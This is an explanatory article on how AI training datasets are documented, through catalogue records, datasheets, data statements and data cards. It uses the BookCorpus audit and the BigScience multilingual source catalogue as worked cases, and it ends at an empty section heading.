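# Dataset catalogues, datasheets and data cards: what they record about AI training data and whether they improve its use

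## What are dataset catalogues and datasheets, and what problem do they address?

A dataset catalogue is a searchable collection of records, each describing one dataset or data source in the same fields. A datasheet is a longer document about a single dataset, in which the dataset's makers answer set questions about why and how they made it and how others should use it. Developers of artificial intelligence use both to describe training datasets, the collections of text, images, sound or other material from which a machine-learning model learns. Flaws in that material tend to reappear in the model's behaviour, and the people who train a model often had no part in assembling its data.

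*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) defines a dataset as an organised collection of data for a defined task. Metadata is information about a dataset, such as its language or licence, not the data itself. A schema is a fixed list of the fields a record must or may contain and the values each field accepts. A search for "fra" finds every French dataset in a catalogue if the schema accepts only standard three-letter codes in the language field, but misses those entered as "French" or "français" if contributors can type anything.

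### One dataset in depth, or many in the same fields

The datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, down to the simplest capacitor, with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset have a similar sheet, with questions covering everything from its motivation to its maintenance. They did not intend datasheets to replace schemas for classifying datasets.

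A data card is similar to a datasheet but shorter. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe it in *Data Cards* as a structured summary of the essential facts about one dataset, especially context that a reader could not infer from the files, such as the intended uses or the reasons for choosing a method. They developed the format with 12 teams at a large technology company and tested drafts on readers from research, law, policy and product design. They think cards should be comparable with one another whatever kind of data they describe, and they offer the card as a complement to the datasheet.

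A catalogue record is shorter still and has a different purpose, which is to help people find and compare datasets. A typical example is the record for David Graff's *European Language Newspaper Text* (1995) at the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an archive of language data at the University of Pennsylvania. The dataset is a corpus, or body of text collected for research. The record's fields list the languages (Portuguese, French and German, with their codes), the type of source, the licence agreement and two applications, language modelling and information retrieval. A description adds that the corpus holds roughly 100 million words of French, about 5.6 million of them from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Someone looking for French text could find this record in a large catalogue in seconds, but couldn't learn from it whether the journalists had agreed to the use or which subjects the newspapers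 covered badly.

A full datasheet has room for such answers, but prose answers are hard to compare, and a developer choosing among forty datasets has to read every datasheet. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, combines features of catalogues and datasheets. Each dataset there can have a dataset card, with standard tags for things like language, size and licence above a page of free prose. The tags work as a catalogue record, and the prose, if someone has written it, works as a short datasheet.

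### Subjects, creators and custodians

Much training data is by people or about them, and catalogue designers use separate terms for the roles involved. For example, when a local newspaper publishes a reader's letter complaining that a named councillor has neglected the park, the reader is a data creator and the councillor is a data subject, a person who is talked to or about in the data. The newspaper is the data custodian, the organisation that owns or manages the material and handles requests for it. Someone who writes in about her own illness is both creator and subject.

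In *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Language Data Sources*, McMillan-Major, De Toni and colleagues (2024) use these terms when describing the BigScience catalogue, which they built to choose sources for a multilingual language model. They also distinguish the custodian from an organisation that holds the rights but leaves day-to-day requests to someone else. A developer who wants the letters page will write to the newspaper, which may have the right to license its own articles but a much weaker claim to its readers' letters. The letter writer and the councillor may never hear of the request.

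### From archives to web crawls

Catalogues of language data are older than the current concern with AI. In the early 1990s, researchers in speech recognition and translation were short of data they could share, because owners kept their collections to themselves or released them on inconsistent terms. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the US defence research agency DARPA backed the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) in 1992 to solve this, on condition that the archive come to support itself through membership and licence fees. A European Commission project led to a similar body, the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), which 16 founding members registered in Luxembourg in February 1995 (ELRA, *History*). A project record on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects,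 lists a catalogue of available resources among the association's first-year results.

Both archives built their catalogues for people who wanted to license data, and the fields suit that purpose. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *European Language Resources Association Catalog (ELRA)* (2000) lists separate contact details for the provider and the copyright holder, and separate prices for research and commercial use. DiPersio and Jaquette's *The LDC Catalog* describes four groups of fields in the schema of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC): discoverability (title, authors, citation), descriptive (language, applications), technical (source, data type) and administrative (licence, documentation). LDC staff review the documentation of each submission, and the archive acts as an intermediary between rights holders and researchers. This work is slow, and LDC's *December 2025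 Newsletter* announced the catalogue's 1,000th corpus 33 years after the consortium was founded.

A record can also remain useful after the data becomes unavailable. LDC's entry for Evan Sandhaus's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2008) now carries a notice that the corpus is no longer available, but it still lists the catalogue number and citation, so a reader of an old paper can identify which corpus it used.

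Jernite and colleagues credit the archives with stability, since every researcher who downloads a corpus gets the same version. But they object that the governing organisation makes all the decisions, which data subjects can neither see nor contest. Open platforms such as Hugging Face let anyone contribute, which leaves submitters to determine whether they have legal grounds to share the data, often without the necessary expertise.

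The datasets then grew much larger. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on a corpus of 3.3 billion words. Jernite and colleagues compare this with Chinchilla, a later model trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Text on that scale comes largely from automated crawls of the web, which nobody reviews page by page. Part of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages collected over eight years.

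In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the term "documentation debt" for developers' reliance on datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset, and collecting only as much data as that budget would cover. This would limit the size of datasets, which would be hard to accept in a field that had been gaining accuracy by adding data.

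### The case of BookCorpus

BookCorpus shows what documentation debt can leave unknown about a dataset, and it is small enough for outsiders to check. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it from free ebooks on Smashwords, a self-publishing site, for a system that matched films to books. They described it in six summary statistics and a short paragraph. By April 2021, other developers had used it to help train more than thirty influential language models, including BERT. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (2021), Bandy and Vincent worked through the whole datasheet template in the makers' place, using files they obtained from the original website.

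Bandy and Vincent found that the dataset had never stated a copyright restriction, but many of the books in it did. One sentence forbidding redistribution for commercial or non-commercial purposes occurs 111 times, a close variant 109 times, and there are hundreds of similar ones. On a plain reading, the dataset's makers should not have distributed these books. Bandy and Vincent leave the legal question to copyright scholars, and note that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, has protected some comparable work. Nobody had told the novelists or asked for their consent. One of them said later that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". Of the 2,680 books that Bandy and Vincent could match to current listings, 323 that had been free now had a price, and buying all 323 would have cost $930.18.

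The makers had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. Of the unique titles, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. There were also 98 empty files. A further check found 655 files below the makers' own minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that much of the text was lost while the dataset was being built.

By the makers' count, 2,865 of the books were romances, a larger share than in BookCorpusOpen, a newer collection from the same site. Some of the novels carry warnings of explicit sexual content, and a language model can reproduce such text for users who have seen no warning. Many authors had included a personal email address in their books for readers. A search using a standard list of obscene words matched 537,878 distinct sentences, though Bandy and Vincent point out that a sentence with a swear word is not necessarily offensive.

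They could only answer "Unknown" to several questions about who had collected the data, what the collectors were paid, over what period they worked, and whether a raw copy of the data survived. The makers could have written these facts down in a few minutes at the time, but by 2021 an outsider could not recover them.

Bandy and Vincent did not test whether any model performed worse because of these defects, and they could not confirm that their files were the version used to train BERT. Nobody had formally examined BookCorpus for about six years, although at just under a billion words it was small enough for two researchers to examine. A catalogue record alone would probably not have exposed the defects. The makers would have entered 11,038 books in good faith and left the licence field empty, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the count without opening the files. In *Updating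 the dataset structure and considerations for using the data*, a Hugging Face contributor, Yalagach, proposed adding the findings to the BookCorpus dataset card, where people about to use the data would be more likely to see them than in a conference paper.

### Five purposes

In interviews that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, machine-learning practitioners said that documentation helps them discover datasets, comply with the law, think beyond short-term benefits and preserve knowledge when a colleague leaves. These are opinions about usefulness, not measurements of it. Five purposes recur across this literature, and a record may serve one well and another hardly at all.

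The oldest purpose of dataset documentation is to help researchers and developers find data. They especially need this help when they work on languages that web crawls cover thinly, where the best material may be in a radio archive or a publisher's back list. Short, uniform fields are enough for this purpose, and the catalogue need not hold the data. McMillan-Major and colleagues give the example of Masader, which provides metadata on Arabic datasets without hosting them.

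The same people then have to judge whether a dataset fits their intended use. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag of words", a tally without word order, which is unsuitable for any task where order matters. Bandy and Vincent cite a later examination of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large filtered web crawl, that found more text from Google's patent site than from English Wikipedia. That might suit a developer of patent software but alarm a developer of a general chatbot, so no single quality score can show whether a dataset fits every use. Participants in the studies by Pushkarna and colleagues also wanted to know where the gaps were, and considered these "known unknowns" as important to a decision as the known facts.

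Getting permission to use data mainly concerns developers and custodians. A licence entry may tell a developer all they need to know; otherwise, they need someone to ask. McMillan-Major and colleagues collected custodians' contact details so that users of the BigScience catalogue could request permission for uses that a licence doesn't grant. Data creators and subjects also have an interest in the decision, even when the custodian alone makes it.

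One purpose of documentation is to help outsiders hold dataset makers to account. These outsiders include regulators, consumer advocates, people whose words are in the data, and communities who live with the resulting systems. Bender and colleagues argue that undocumented training data does harm "without recourse", since nobody can examine what caused it. They claim only that documentation allows for potential accountability. Makers write their own datasheets, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, so outsiders also need a way to check the entries and the power to act on false ones.

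The last purpose, reflection, is for the dataset's makers. Gebru and colleagues want them to read every question before collecting any data, while an awkward question about consent can still change the plan, and therefore oppose automating the process. Pushkarna and colleagues report that writing data cards led some teams to consider why their own data had so many unknown values. McMillan-Major and colleagues applied the same principle by documenting potential sources before collecting from them. For BookCorpus, documentation came too late to serve this purpose. Reflection also conflicts with making data easy to find, because a catalogue of thousands of datasets needs fields that contributors can fill in quickly or leave to software, and quick entries give makers little occasion to reflect.

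## What do datasheets, data statements and data cards ask?

Between 2017 and 2019 several research groups, most of them in the United States, began to design templates for documenting datasets and models. According to McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, the datasheet is modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components, the data statement on descriptions of participants in medical and social research, and the Dataset Nutrition Label on food labels. Researchers at Google developed the data card for readers in many different jobs. These origins explain much of what each template covers and leaves out.

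### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues point out that a small variation in a capacitor may look insignificant in isolation but have serious consequences in some circuits. Dataset makers face a similar problem because they cannot foresee every model that others will train on their data. The analogy is imperfect, because component datasheets complement international standards for manufacturing conditions and tests, whereas machine learning had no standard process even for describing a dataset.

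Gebru and colleagues first tried their questions on two well-known datasets and refined them. They then gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies, at about the time they posted a first draft of the paper in March 2018. The final text came out in 2021. The final list has 57 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group ends with "Any other comments?", so 50 of the questions have a subject of their own. In paraphrase, they include:

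- Motivation (4 questions): Why did the makers create the dataset? Who paid for it?
- Composition (16): What does each item represent, and how many are there? If the items are a sample, how representative is it? Could a reader identify a person from the data?
- Collection (12): Who collected the data, and what did they earn? Did the people in the data know about the collection and consent to it? Can they withdraw their consent?
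- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (4): What did the makers change or remove? Did they keep the raw data?
- Uses (6): What have people already used the dataset for? Are there tasks for which nobody should use it?
- Distribution (7): Under what licence or terms will the makers release the data? Have third parties imposed restrictions of their own?
- Maintenance (8): Who will host the dataset, and how can users contact its owner? Will the makers correct errors, and how will users hear about it?

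Eight of the questions on composition and collection apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues include any text that people wrote, so the makers of a newspaper corpus have to answer these questions too.

An early draft had a separate group of questions on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid it, but were more likely to answer the same questions when these were placed under the relevant stage of the work. After a review by lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced the questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones. The makers now reproduce the exact wording of the notice they gave people, for example, without having to judge whether it satisfied the law. A datasheet therefore contains some of the facts a lawyer would need to reach a legal verdict, but not the verdict itself.

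Many of the questions could be answered yes or no, but nearly all of these also call for a description or a link. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating any part of the process, including simple counts that software could supply. They accept that writing datasheets by hand takes time and that employers would have to allow for it. They also expect some questions to be irrelevant or unanswerable, and prefer a datasheet with gaps to none.

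### Data statements

None of the 57 questions is specifically about language. Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers of language datasets add questions from the data statement, a template for text and speech datasets that Bender and Friedman proposed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). Researchers in psychology and medicine routinely report who their participants were, so that readers can judge who a result applies to. In language research, many papers did not even name the language they studied. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences where the share was between 33% and 81%, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English.

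The original template has nine elements. The dataset's makers explain why they chose the texts, then describe the language variety, the speakers, the annotators (people who label or transcribe the data), the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the genre and topic, and the recording quality. Another element covers any other relevant information, and an appendix contains the statements for any older datasets included in the new one. There is also a short form of 60 to 100 words for papers that only use the dataset.

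The makers identify the language variety with a standard code and describe it in prose. For instance, the code "yue-Hant-HK" means Cantonese written in traditional characters in Hong Kong, and the prose might add that the writers also speak Mandarin. "Chinese" would be too broad, since varieties of a language can differ in ways that affect software.

Details of the speakers matter for the same reason. Pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with age, gender, ethnicity and social class. People's first language affects how they speak a second, and some medical conditions affect speech directly. Software trained on one group's language may therefore fail on another's. Bender and Friedman give an invented example. A US university hospital shares a program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The component that identifies English was trained on edited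 American and British text, so it discards most of the relevant tweets from Abuja as "not English". A data statement for that component would have given the Nigerian staff a reason to ask for a replacement.

Annotators' backgrounds affect how they perceive what they label. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for a dataset of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The dataset's makers had recruited 16 expert annotators for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with racism and other forms of discrimination. All 16 were between 20 and 40, 13 were women, and 12 were native speakers of Danish only. The tweets were in English, and about 23% were reactions to one Australian television show. A developer building a filter for British schools might accept all this, but would want to know it first. The makers hired the other 1,065 annotators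 online. The statement gives the regions where most of them lived, but according to the statement, nothing is known about them beyond their country of residence.

Such details can also identify people, especially in a small group. Bender and Friedman recommend asking speakers and annotators for permission to publish them, and giving ranges instead of exact values where necessary. Their two worked examples show that people can write a data statement, at least with help from the dataset's makers. They did not test whether data statements reduce bias, and argued that nobody could test this until the practice spread.

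The template has since grown. At an online workshop in May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets and practised writing statements. The organisers then revised the template using the participants' comments and a comparison with the datasheet. The third version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has 17 elements, including distribution, maintenance and ethical review. It replaces "speaker" with "language user", which also covers people who sign or write. McMillan-Major and Bender advise dataset makers to draft the statement before collecting any data, to publish it in the languages of the dataset, and to state when they do not know something.

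### Data cards and the Dataset Nutrition Label

A product manager or a lawyer may have to approve a dataset without opening it, and a long technical document doesn't help them much. Pushkarna and colleagues found that people in their studies considered most transparency documents opaque. When they asked 30 experts inside the company for an example of good documentation, none could give one, though they quickly offered bad ones. Over 24 months, the researchers helped teams write 22 data cards and merged the recurring questions into a template with 31 themes. They then surveyed 191 people in the company to learn which themes mattered most to people in different jobs.

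The template consists of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer, which may be a tick-box, a number, a chart or a paragraph. Blocks on the same subject form a row, and the answers become more detailed from left to right, so that readers can stop when they have learned enough. Pushkarna and colleagues name the three levels of detail after optical instruments:

- A telescope is a general question that applies to many datasets, such as whether the data contains sensitive human attributes. The maker ticks race, gender, language, religion, disability and so on.
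- A periscope is about the particular dataset. For each attribute, did the makers collect it on purpose, or can someone infer it from the rest?
- A microscope is about reasons. Why did the makers include these attributes, and how might that affect the use of the data?

Makers found telescope questions the easiest to answer, but the answers were of relatively little use. Microscope questions were the hardest because makers had to put into words knowledge they had never written down, but the answers helped both makers and readers assess risks. One possible compromise on automation is to automate only some answers. Software can often answer periscope questions, such as those about counts and statistics, more accurately than a person can, but readers objected to automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons.

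One finished data card describes images in which annotators marked people's apparent age and gender. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the company's reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. The makers investigated and added a section on the size of the boxes that annotators drew around people. Of the boxes with both labels unknown, 48.5% covered less than 1% of the image, compared with 17.2% of those with both labels known. Many of the people were too small or too hidden to judge, which readers could not have learned from the percentage of unknown labels alone.

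The data card also covers some practical matters in more detail than the other templates. Dataset makers use it to state how long users may keep a copy and how they must delete it, whether the data can be safely combined with other datasets, and whether users may work with only a sample. Pushkarna and colleagues also provide a grid for generating further questions about subjects that arise throughout a dataset's life. For consent, these include who set the terms, when they expire, and when the makers must ask people again.

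The Dataset Nutrition Label, from the Data Nutrition Project, is a brief summary in a standard format. In their comparison of templates, McMillan-Major and colleagues say the label is meant for experts and non-experts, and the datasheet for experts. A later edition of the label added intended uses and borrowed some of the datasheet's questions. Food labels are hard to imitate for datasets because shoppers want the same few quantities for every product, whereas few quantities are equally meaningful for a set of medical scans and a collection of novels.

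### The same dataset in three templates

To see how the templates differ in practice, suppose a university team compiles 20 hours of calls to a phone-in programme on a radio station in Mombasa, Kenya. The 80 callers, most of them over 50, speak the coastal variety of Swahili and sometimes switch to English. Some give their names or talk about an illness. The presenter announced on air that the station would share recordings with researchers, but nobody asked the callers individually. Four students from Nairobi, who grew up speaking other languages at home, transcribed the calls. The station owns the recordings and allows non-commercial research on request.

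In a datasheet, the team would have to document consent, the weakest part of the project. The team would quote the announcement, admit that no caller gave individual consent, and explain whether callers could still withdraw. It would also state how it chose these 20 hours from the station's archive, what it paid the students, and what restrictions the station had imposed. But it could answer every question without mentioning that the callers speak a coastal variety of Swahili. It might also leave out their ages, because the relevant question covers only groups that the dataset itself identifies.

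The original data statement would record these facts. The team would enter the code "sw-KE", for Swahili as used in Kenya, and describe the coastal variety and the switches to English. They would give the callers' ages and the students' first languages, and note that callers spoke spontaneously by telephone to a host and a local audience. A developer could predict from this that a speech recogniser trained on the calls might be less accurate for teenagers in Nairobi, and might suspect that the students had misheard some coastal words. The nine elements don't specifically cover licences, consent or a contact at the station, although the team could add these under "other".

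A data card would show at a glance that the dataset is audio, contains health data and has conditional access. Further along the row, the team would explain that the callers had volunteered the names and illnesses, and what it had done to protect them. It would also warn against combining the calls with other data that could reveal who the callers were. The reader would learn less about the speech itself, because the general template includes language mainly as one of the human attributes to tick, and Pushkarna and colleagues left most questions about particular types of data to optional blocks. The team could add rows on dialect and line quality, but its card would then be harder to compare with others.

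### A datasheet for speech

Specialists can also extend a general template for their own field. For *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and 178 studies. They then wrote 28 questions based on the problems they found, adding to the original 57.

Several of the additions would improve the record of the Mombasa calls. The team would have to say how the transcripts mark a switch from Swahili to English, and how well the students knew the dialect. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research that traced more than 15% of speech recognition errors to mistakes in the reference transcripts. The team would also have to say whether they removed personal details from the transcripts, the audio or both. Makers often remove them only from the transcripts, so anyone who plays the recording can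 still hear the caller's name.

A question about background noise is social as well as technical, because noise levels tend to be higher where poorer people live. A team that discards noisy recordings may therefore exclude poorer speakers. A general template would be unlikely to prompt a team to consider this.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried to answer the questions for five popular speech datasets, using what the makers had published. They could not answer many of the questions, and found details of redaction for only one dataset, a collection of African American speech. They conclude that makers need the questions while still building a dataset. The five trials support this, but do not show that makers would be willing to answer 85 questions.

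### Six topics compared

The table below compares how the templates cover six topics that matter to people searching for data or seeking permission to use it. The data statement column refers to the 2018 version unless it gives another year.

| Topic | Datasheet | Data statement | Data card | Added speech questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | No specific question | Standard code and prose description | Tick-box among human attributes | Language groups, their definitions and shares; switching between languages |
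| Locations | Geographic coverage, as one test of a sample | Place of speech; regional variety | Tick-box for geography; representation of people | Recording environment |
| Custodians | Creator, funder, host, contact for the owner | None; curators' names and roles in 2024 | Publisher, owning team and contacts | None |
| Availability | Whether, how and when others can get the data | None; distribution element in 2024 | Access conditions, links, retention and deletion | Parts available only on request; sample versions |
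| Licences | Licence, terms of use, fees, third-party restrictions | None | Part of a theme on regulation and compliance | None |
| Personal data | Identifiability, sensitive content, notice, consent, retention | Demographics of speakers and annotators, with advice on privacy | Types of sensitive data, fields affected, intention, safeguards | Consent to release details of speakers; redaction |

The entries on custodians mostly concern the finished dataset. If the university publishes the Mombasa calls, the contact field gives the university's address, but a developer who wants more recordings has to write to the radio station. In a datasheet, the station might appear only as a third party that imposed restrictions. The data card covers sources more directly, with space for each original source and a link to its access policy. The newspaper, archive or broadcaster behind a dataset is not the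 main subject of any of the three templates.

### Free text and fixed fields

Template designers have to decide how much free text to allow. Free text lets dataset makers record reasons, doubts and partial knowledge. For example, the statement on the hate speech tweets records that they include at least Australian and American English, and that no information is available on other varieties. With only a menu of language codes, the makers would have had to select those two and hide the uncertainty, or select plain "English" and lose the detail. However, developers cannot reliably search or sort free-text answers.

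Fixed fields solve that problem, and software can process them far more easily. But they allow comparison only if everyone means the same thing by an entry. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found three definitions of accent among the five speech datasets they examined. Contributors to Common Voice described their own accents in an open field. VoxPopuli's makers classified speakers by country of origin, and LibriSpeech's makers relied on how accurately a recogniser for standard English transcribed each recording. A tick-box for "accented speech" would have made these definitions look equivalent, even though a Scot with a mild accent might count as accented in one dataset and not in another.

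People also fill in fixed fields carelessly when they are in a hurry. Pushkarna and colleagues saw makers start from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, which saved time but copied inaccurate answers into the new card. Free text can be copied just as easily. Some makers also entered "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers could not tell whether the answer was unknown or the question did not apply. A separate "unknown" option would help with this, and the Google template includes one in several of its lists.

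Bender and Friedman had anticipated this copying in 2018. In their scenario, a professional association makes data statements compulsory ten years later, with strict fields designed for automatic analysis. Reviewers then reject papers from under-represented regions because their statements are incomplete, and other researchers stop building new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman concluded that the field should use data statements widely before standardising them, and offer mentoring to authors. The scenario is a guess, but strict fields do have a drawback, because they are easiest to complete for well-staffed institutions that already hold the information in the required form.

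Most designers combine short, fixed answers with free text. The data statement puts a language code beside a description, and the data card puts tick-boxes beside explanations. This works well when the two agree. In the finished card for the images of people, the short licence field has "CC-BY-SA 4.0", which requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same terms. The explanation next to it lists the annotations under CC BY 4.0, which has no such condition, and the images under CC BY 2.0. If the explanation is correct, a developer who filtered datasets by the short field would get the wrong terms for both the annotations and the images.

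## How was the BigScience catalogue built, and what did it cover?

The BigScience catalogue has separate records for newspapers, archives and broadcasters, which templates for finished datasets cover only in passing. It came out of BigScience, a one-year research project that began in May 2021 and drew more than a thousand participants. Hugging Face started the project with two French public bodies for scientific computing. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), one of the founding goals was to build an openly available multilingual language model about as large as GPT-3, with better documented and more representative training data.

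### Documenting sources before collecting them

Before anyone downloaded the data, volunteers in the BigScience project recorded what each source was, who managed it and on what terms others could use it. Meanwhile, other groups worked on rules for governing the data and software for processing it. If a record showed a problem with permission or privacy, the team could still leave the source out without wasting much work.

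The team also wanted speakers of each language to choose its sources. A Swahili speaker can judge whether a website reflects how people write, whereas an automated crawl takes whatever a program identifies as Swahili. McMillan-Major and colleagues defined representativeness by place and social context, so they looked for data from the relevant dialects and regions of each target language. For French, that would mean Senegal and Quebec as well as France.

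BigScience chose 13 target language groups: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Indic languages, Indonesian, Niger-Congo languages (a large African family that includes Swahili), Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese and programming languages. The choice depended largely on which languages the participants knew. Russian, German and Japanese are not on the list.

### The form

The designers first asked each BigScience working group what it needed to know about a source, and received almost 40 categories of metadata. They grouped and ranked these, weighing the value of each answer against the effort of finding it, and prioritised questions that made sense for many languages and kinds of source. The resulting online form was in English. Most of its questions were multiple choice, with space for answers not listed.

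They then tested the form on the newspaper *Le Monde* and the company that publishes it. Some questions did not suit every kind of resource, especially those about how to process the data. A newspaper has articles in some file format, for example, but a publishing company may own many titles in many formats. The designers therefore created three types of entry:

- A primary source is a single source of text or speech, such as a newspaper, radio station, website or book collection.
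- A processed dataset is one that somebody has already prepared for language technology.
- A language organisation is a body or person that holds or manages language sources of various kinds.

Volunteers first chose the type of entry, and the software adjusted the later questions to match. Every entry needed languages, locations and contact details for an owner or custodian. For primary sources and processed datasets, volunteers also answered questions about availability, licences, personal data, the kind of material and its medium. For a processed dataset, they had to say whether its makers had created the content or taken it from elsewhere. If it came from elsewhere, volunteers could link the dataset to existing entries for its sources and state whether its licence agreed with the sources' licences. For example, a volunteer entering BookCorpus would have been asked whether its licence agreed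 with those of the books, and might have opened a few of them to check.

To record languages, volunteers selected a target group from a menu, then an individual language if the group was Indic or Niger-Congo. They could add any other language from a list based on BCP-47, the standard for language codes such as "sw-KE". They could also note dialects or switching between languages in a comment box.

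Volunteers recorded locations more loosely, using either or both of two menus. One listed large areas, from "world-wide" through continents to regions such as Western Africa, and the other listed countries and territories. The software saved all the tags in a single list. These tags described where the data creators mainly lived. Volunteers entered the custodian's location separately, since a library in London may hold newspapers from Lagos.

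The last part of the form covered the medium (text, audiovisual, images or a combination), the file format and the size. Few people know how many megabytes a newspaper archive contains, so volunteers chose a unit, such as an article, episode or book. They estimated the number of units and the average number of words in each, to the nearest power of ten.

The site had two other modes. In validation mode, a second person could review an entry section by section, correct it and mark it as checked. The catalogue kept both versions. The map mode showed how many entries came from each country, based on where either the creators or the custodians were located. Users could filter the map by type of resource, licence or medium, and a pie chart showed the share of each language.

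### An entry for a Swahili newspaper archive

Suppose that a volunteer knows of *Gazeti la Ziwa*, an invented weekly newspaper published in Mwanza, Tanzania, from 1985 to 2009. A university library in the city has scanned the bound volumes and used software to turn the images into text. The volunteer's entry might look like this:

| Part of the form | Answers |
|---|---|
| General information | Primary source; *Gazeti la Ziwa* archive; a unique identifier; the library's web page; "Weekly newspaper from Mwanza, 1985–2009, mostly local news and readers' letters" |
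| Languages | Niger-Congo group, then Swahili; comment: "Some Sukuma words, some advertisements in English" |
| Location of creators | Eastern Africa; Tanzania |
| Custodian | Not yet in the catalogue; the university library; library, museum or archive; Tanzania; the librarian's email address |
| Availability | No direct download, but the custodian has a contact address for requests |
| Licence | Explicit terms: copyright, all rights reserved; text of the printed notice |
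| Personal data | Yes: names and addresses very likely, telephone numbers somewhat likely, political opinions and health details very likely |
| Kind of source | Collection; news articles |
| Medium and format | Text; PDF; transcribed from images |
| Size | Unit: article; tens of thousands of articles; hundreds of words in each |

A developer searching for African news text could find this entry, see that the archive is under copyright, and write to the librarian. The library manages requests but may not own the rights, so the volunteer could add another entry for the publisher as a language organisation. If a researcher later labelled 2,000 of the articles by subject and released them, the labelled articles would be a processed dataset, with a link back to the archive.

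The size estimate is very rough. An archive of 30,000 articles of about 300 words each would contain 9 million words, but the ranges in the entry would also fit a total of 1 million or nearly 100 million. The years of publication appear only in the description because the form has no field for them, so nobody could filter the catalogue for newspapers from the 1980s. The form also has no field for the age or social background of the writers, which a data statement would cover.

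### The hackathons

The team collected most of the early entries at six online hackathons, held between October and December 2021 and lasting one to six hours each. They focused on African languages, Asian languages, Basque, English in the Americas and Europe, English in the Indo-Pacific, and Spanish in Latin America. Three groups of machine-learning researchers and enthusiasts helped run them: Masakhane for African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo for Asian languages, and LatinX in AI for Latin American Spanish. Volunteers had a written guide and could ask an organiser questions.

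Forty-one people contributed entries, fewer than the team had hoped. Eleven of them answered a survey afterwards, and most of these had heard of the events through BigScience or its partners. Six had submitted sources only for languages they spoke well. Three had submitted sources for almost all the target languages, most of which they did not know. Eleven replies are too few to show how common it was to submit sources in unfamiliar languages, but at least some contributors could not have judged whether their sources represented the language.

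BigScience offered no reward for taking part. SEACrowd, a later catalogue of datasets for Southeast Asian languages, gathered 498 records between November 2023 and June 2024 with a team of 86 co-authors and 23 other contributors. Its submission form, *Public SEA Datasheets*, has a deadline after which entries earn no points. Such credit may attract volunteers, but SEACrowd also ran for more than seven months, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of credit from that of time.

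### What the volunteers found

By the end of the last hackathon, the catalogue had 192 entries, of which 98 (51%) were primary sources, 64 (33%) were processed datasets and 30 (16%) were organisations. The large share of primary sources is the catalogue's main achievement, because most of them would not have appeared in a list of published datasets.

The number of languages is less certain. McMillan-Major and colleagues report 955 different language tags in their 2024 article. An earlier version, *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022), reports 432 for the same 192 entries. Both report that 380 languages appear in only one or two entries. If there were 955 different languages, the other 575 would each appear in at least three entries, which is hard to believe when isiZulu had four and most Niger-Congo languages had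 three or fewer. The figure of 432 is more plausible, and 955 may be the total number of times tags were used.

Most languages barely appear by either count. The 380 include 10 from the Niger-Congo target group, such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda, and 12 varieties of Arabic. A single multilingual entry, such as a large translation project, can add dozens of language tags while offering developers little text in any one language.

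English appeared in 60 entries and Spanish in 36. Chinese appeared in 20, fewer than Vietnamese (29) or Basque (23). Basque has far fewer speakers than Chinese, but it had its own hackathon. McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute the imbalance both to the supply of sources and to the languages participants knew.

The first location tag was Asia for 61 entries, Europe for 46, Africa for 18, Latin America and the Caribbean for 17, North America for 11 and Oceania for five. Another two entries were tagged North Africa and 21 were tagged "world-wide". The search for regional varieties worked well for some languages. Spanish had 15 tags for Latin America and 11 for Europe, and English had 10 for Asia and six for Africa. The search worked less well for Portuguese, which had five tags for Europe and only two for Latin America, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Another 11 Portuguese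 entries were tagged "world-wide" and may include some Brazilian material.

The catalogue has no signed languages and covers mainly written material, although the team had encouraged volunteers to look for radio programmes and podcasts. Two thirds of the 192 entries contained only text, and five were purely audiovisual. Most of the text came from the internet and book archives, and none came from private settings such as medical consultations. McMillan-Major and colleagues assume that some age groups and social classes are over-represented because internet use is uneven, but the form collected no data that could confirm this.

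### Flexible fields and the cost of adding them up

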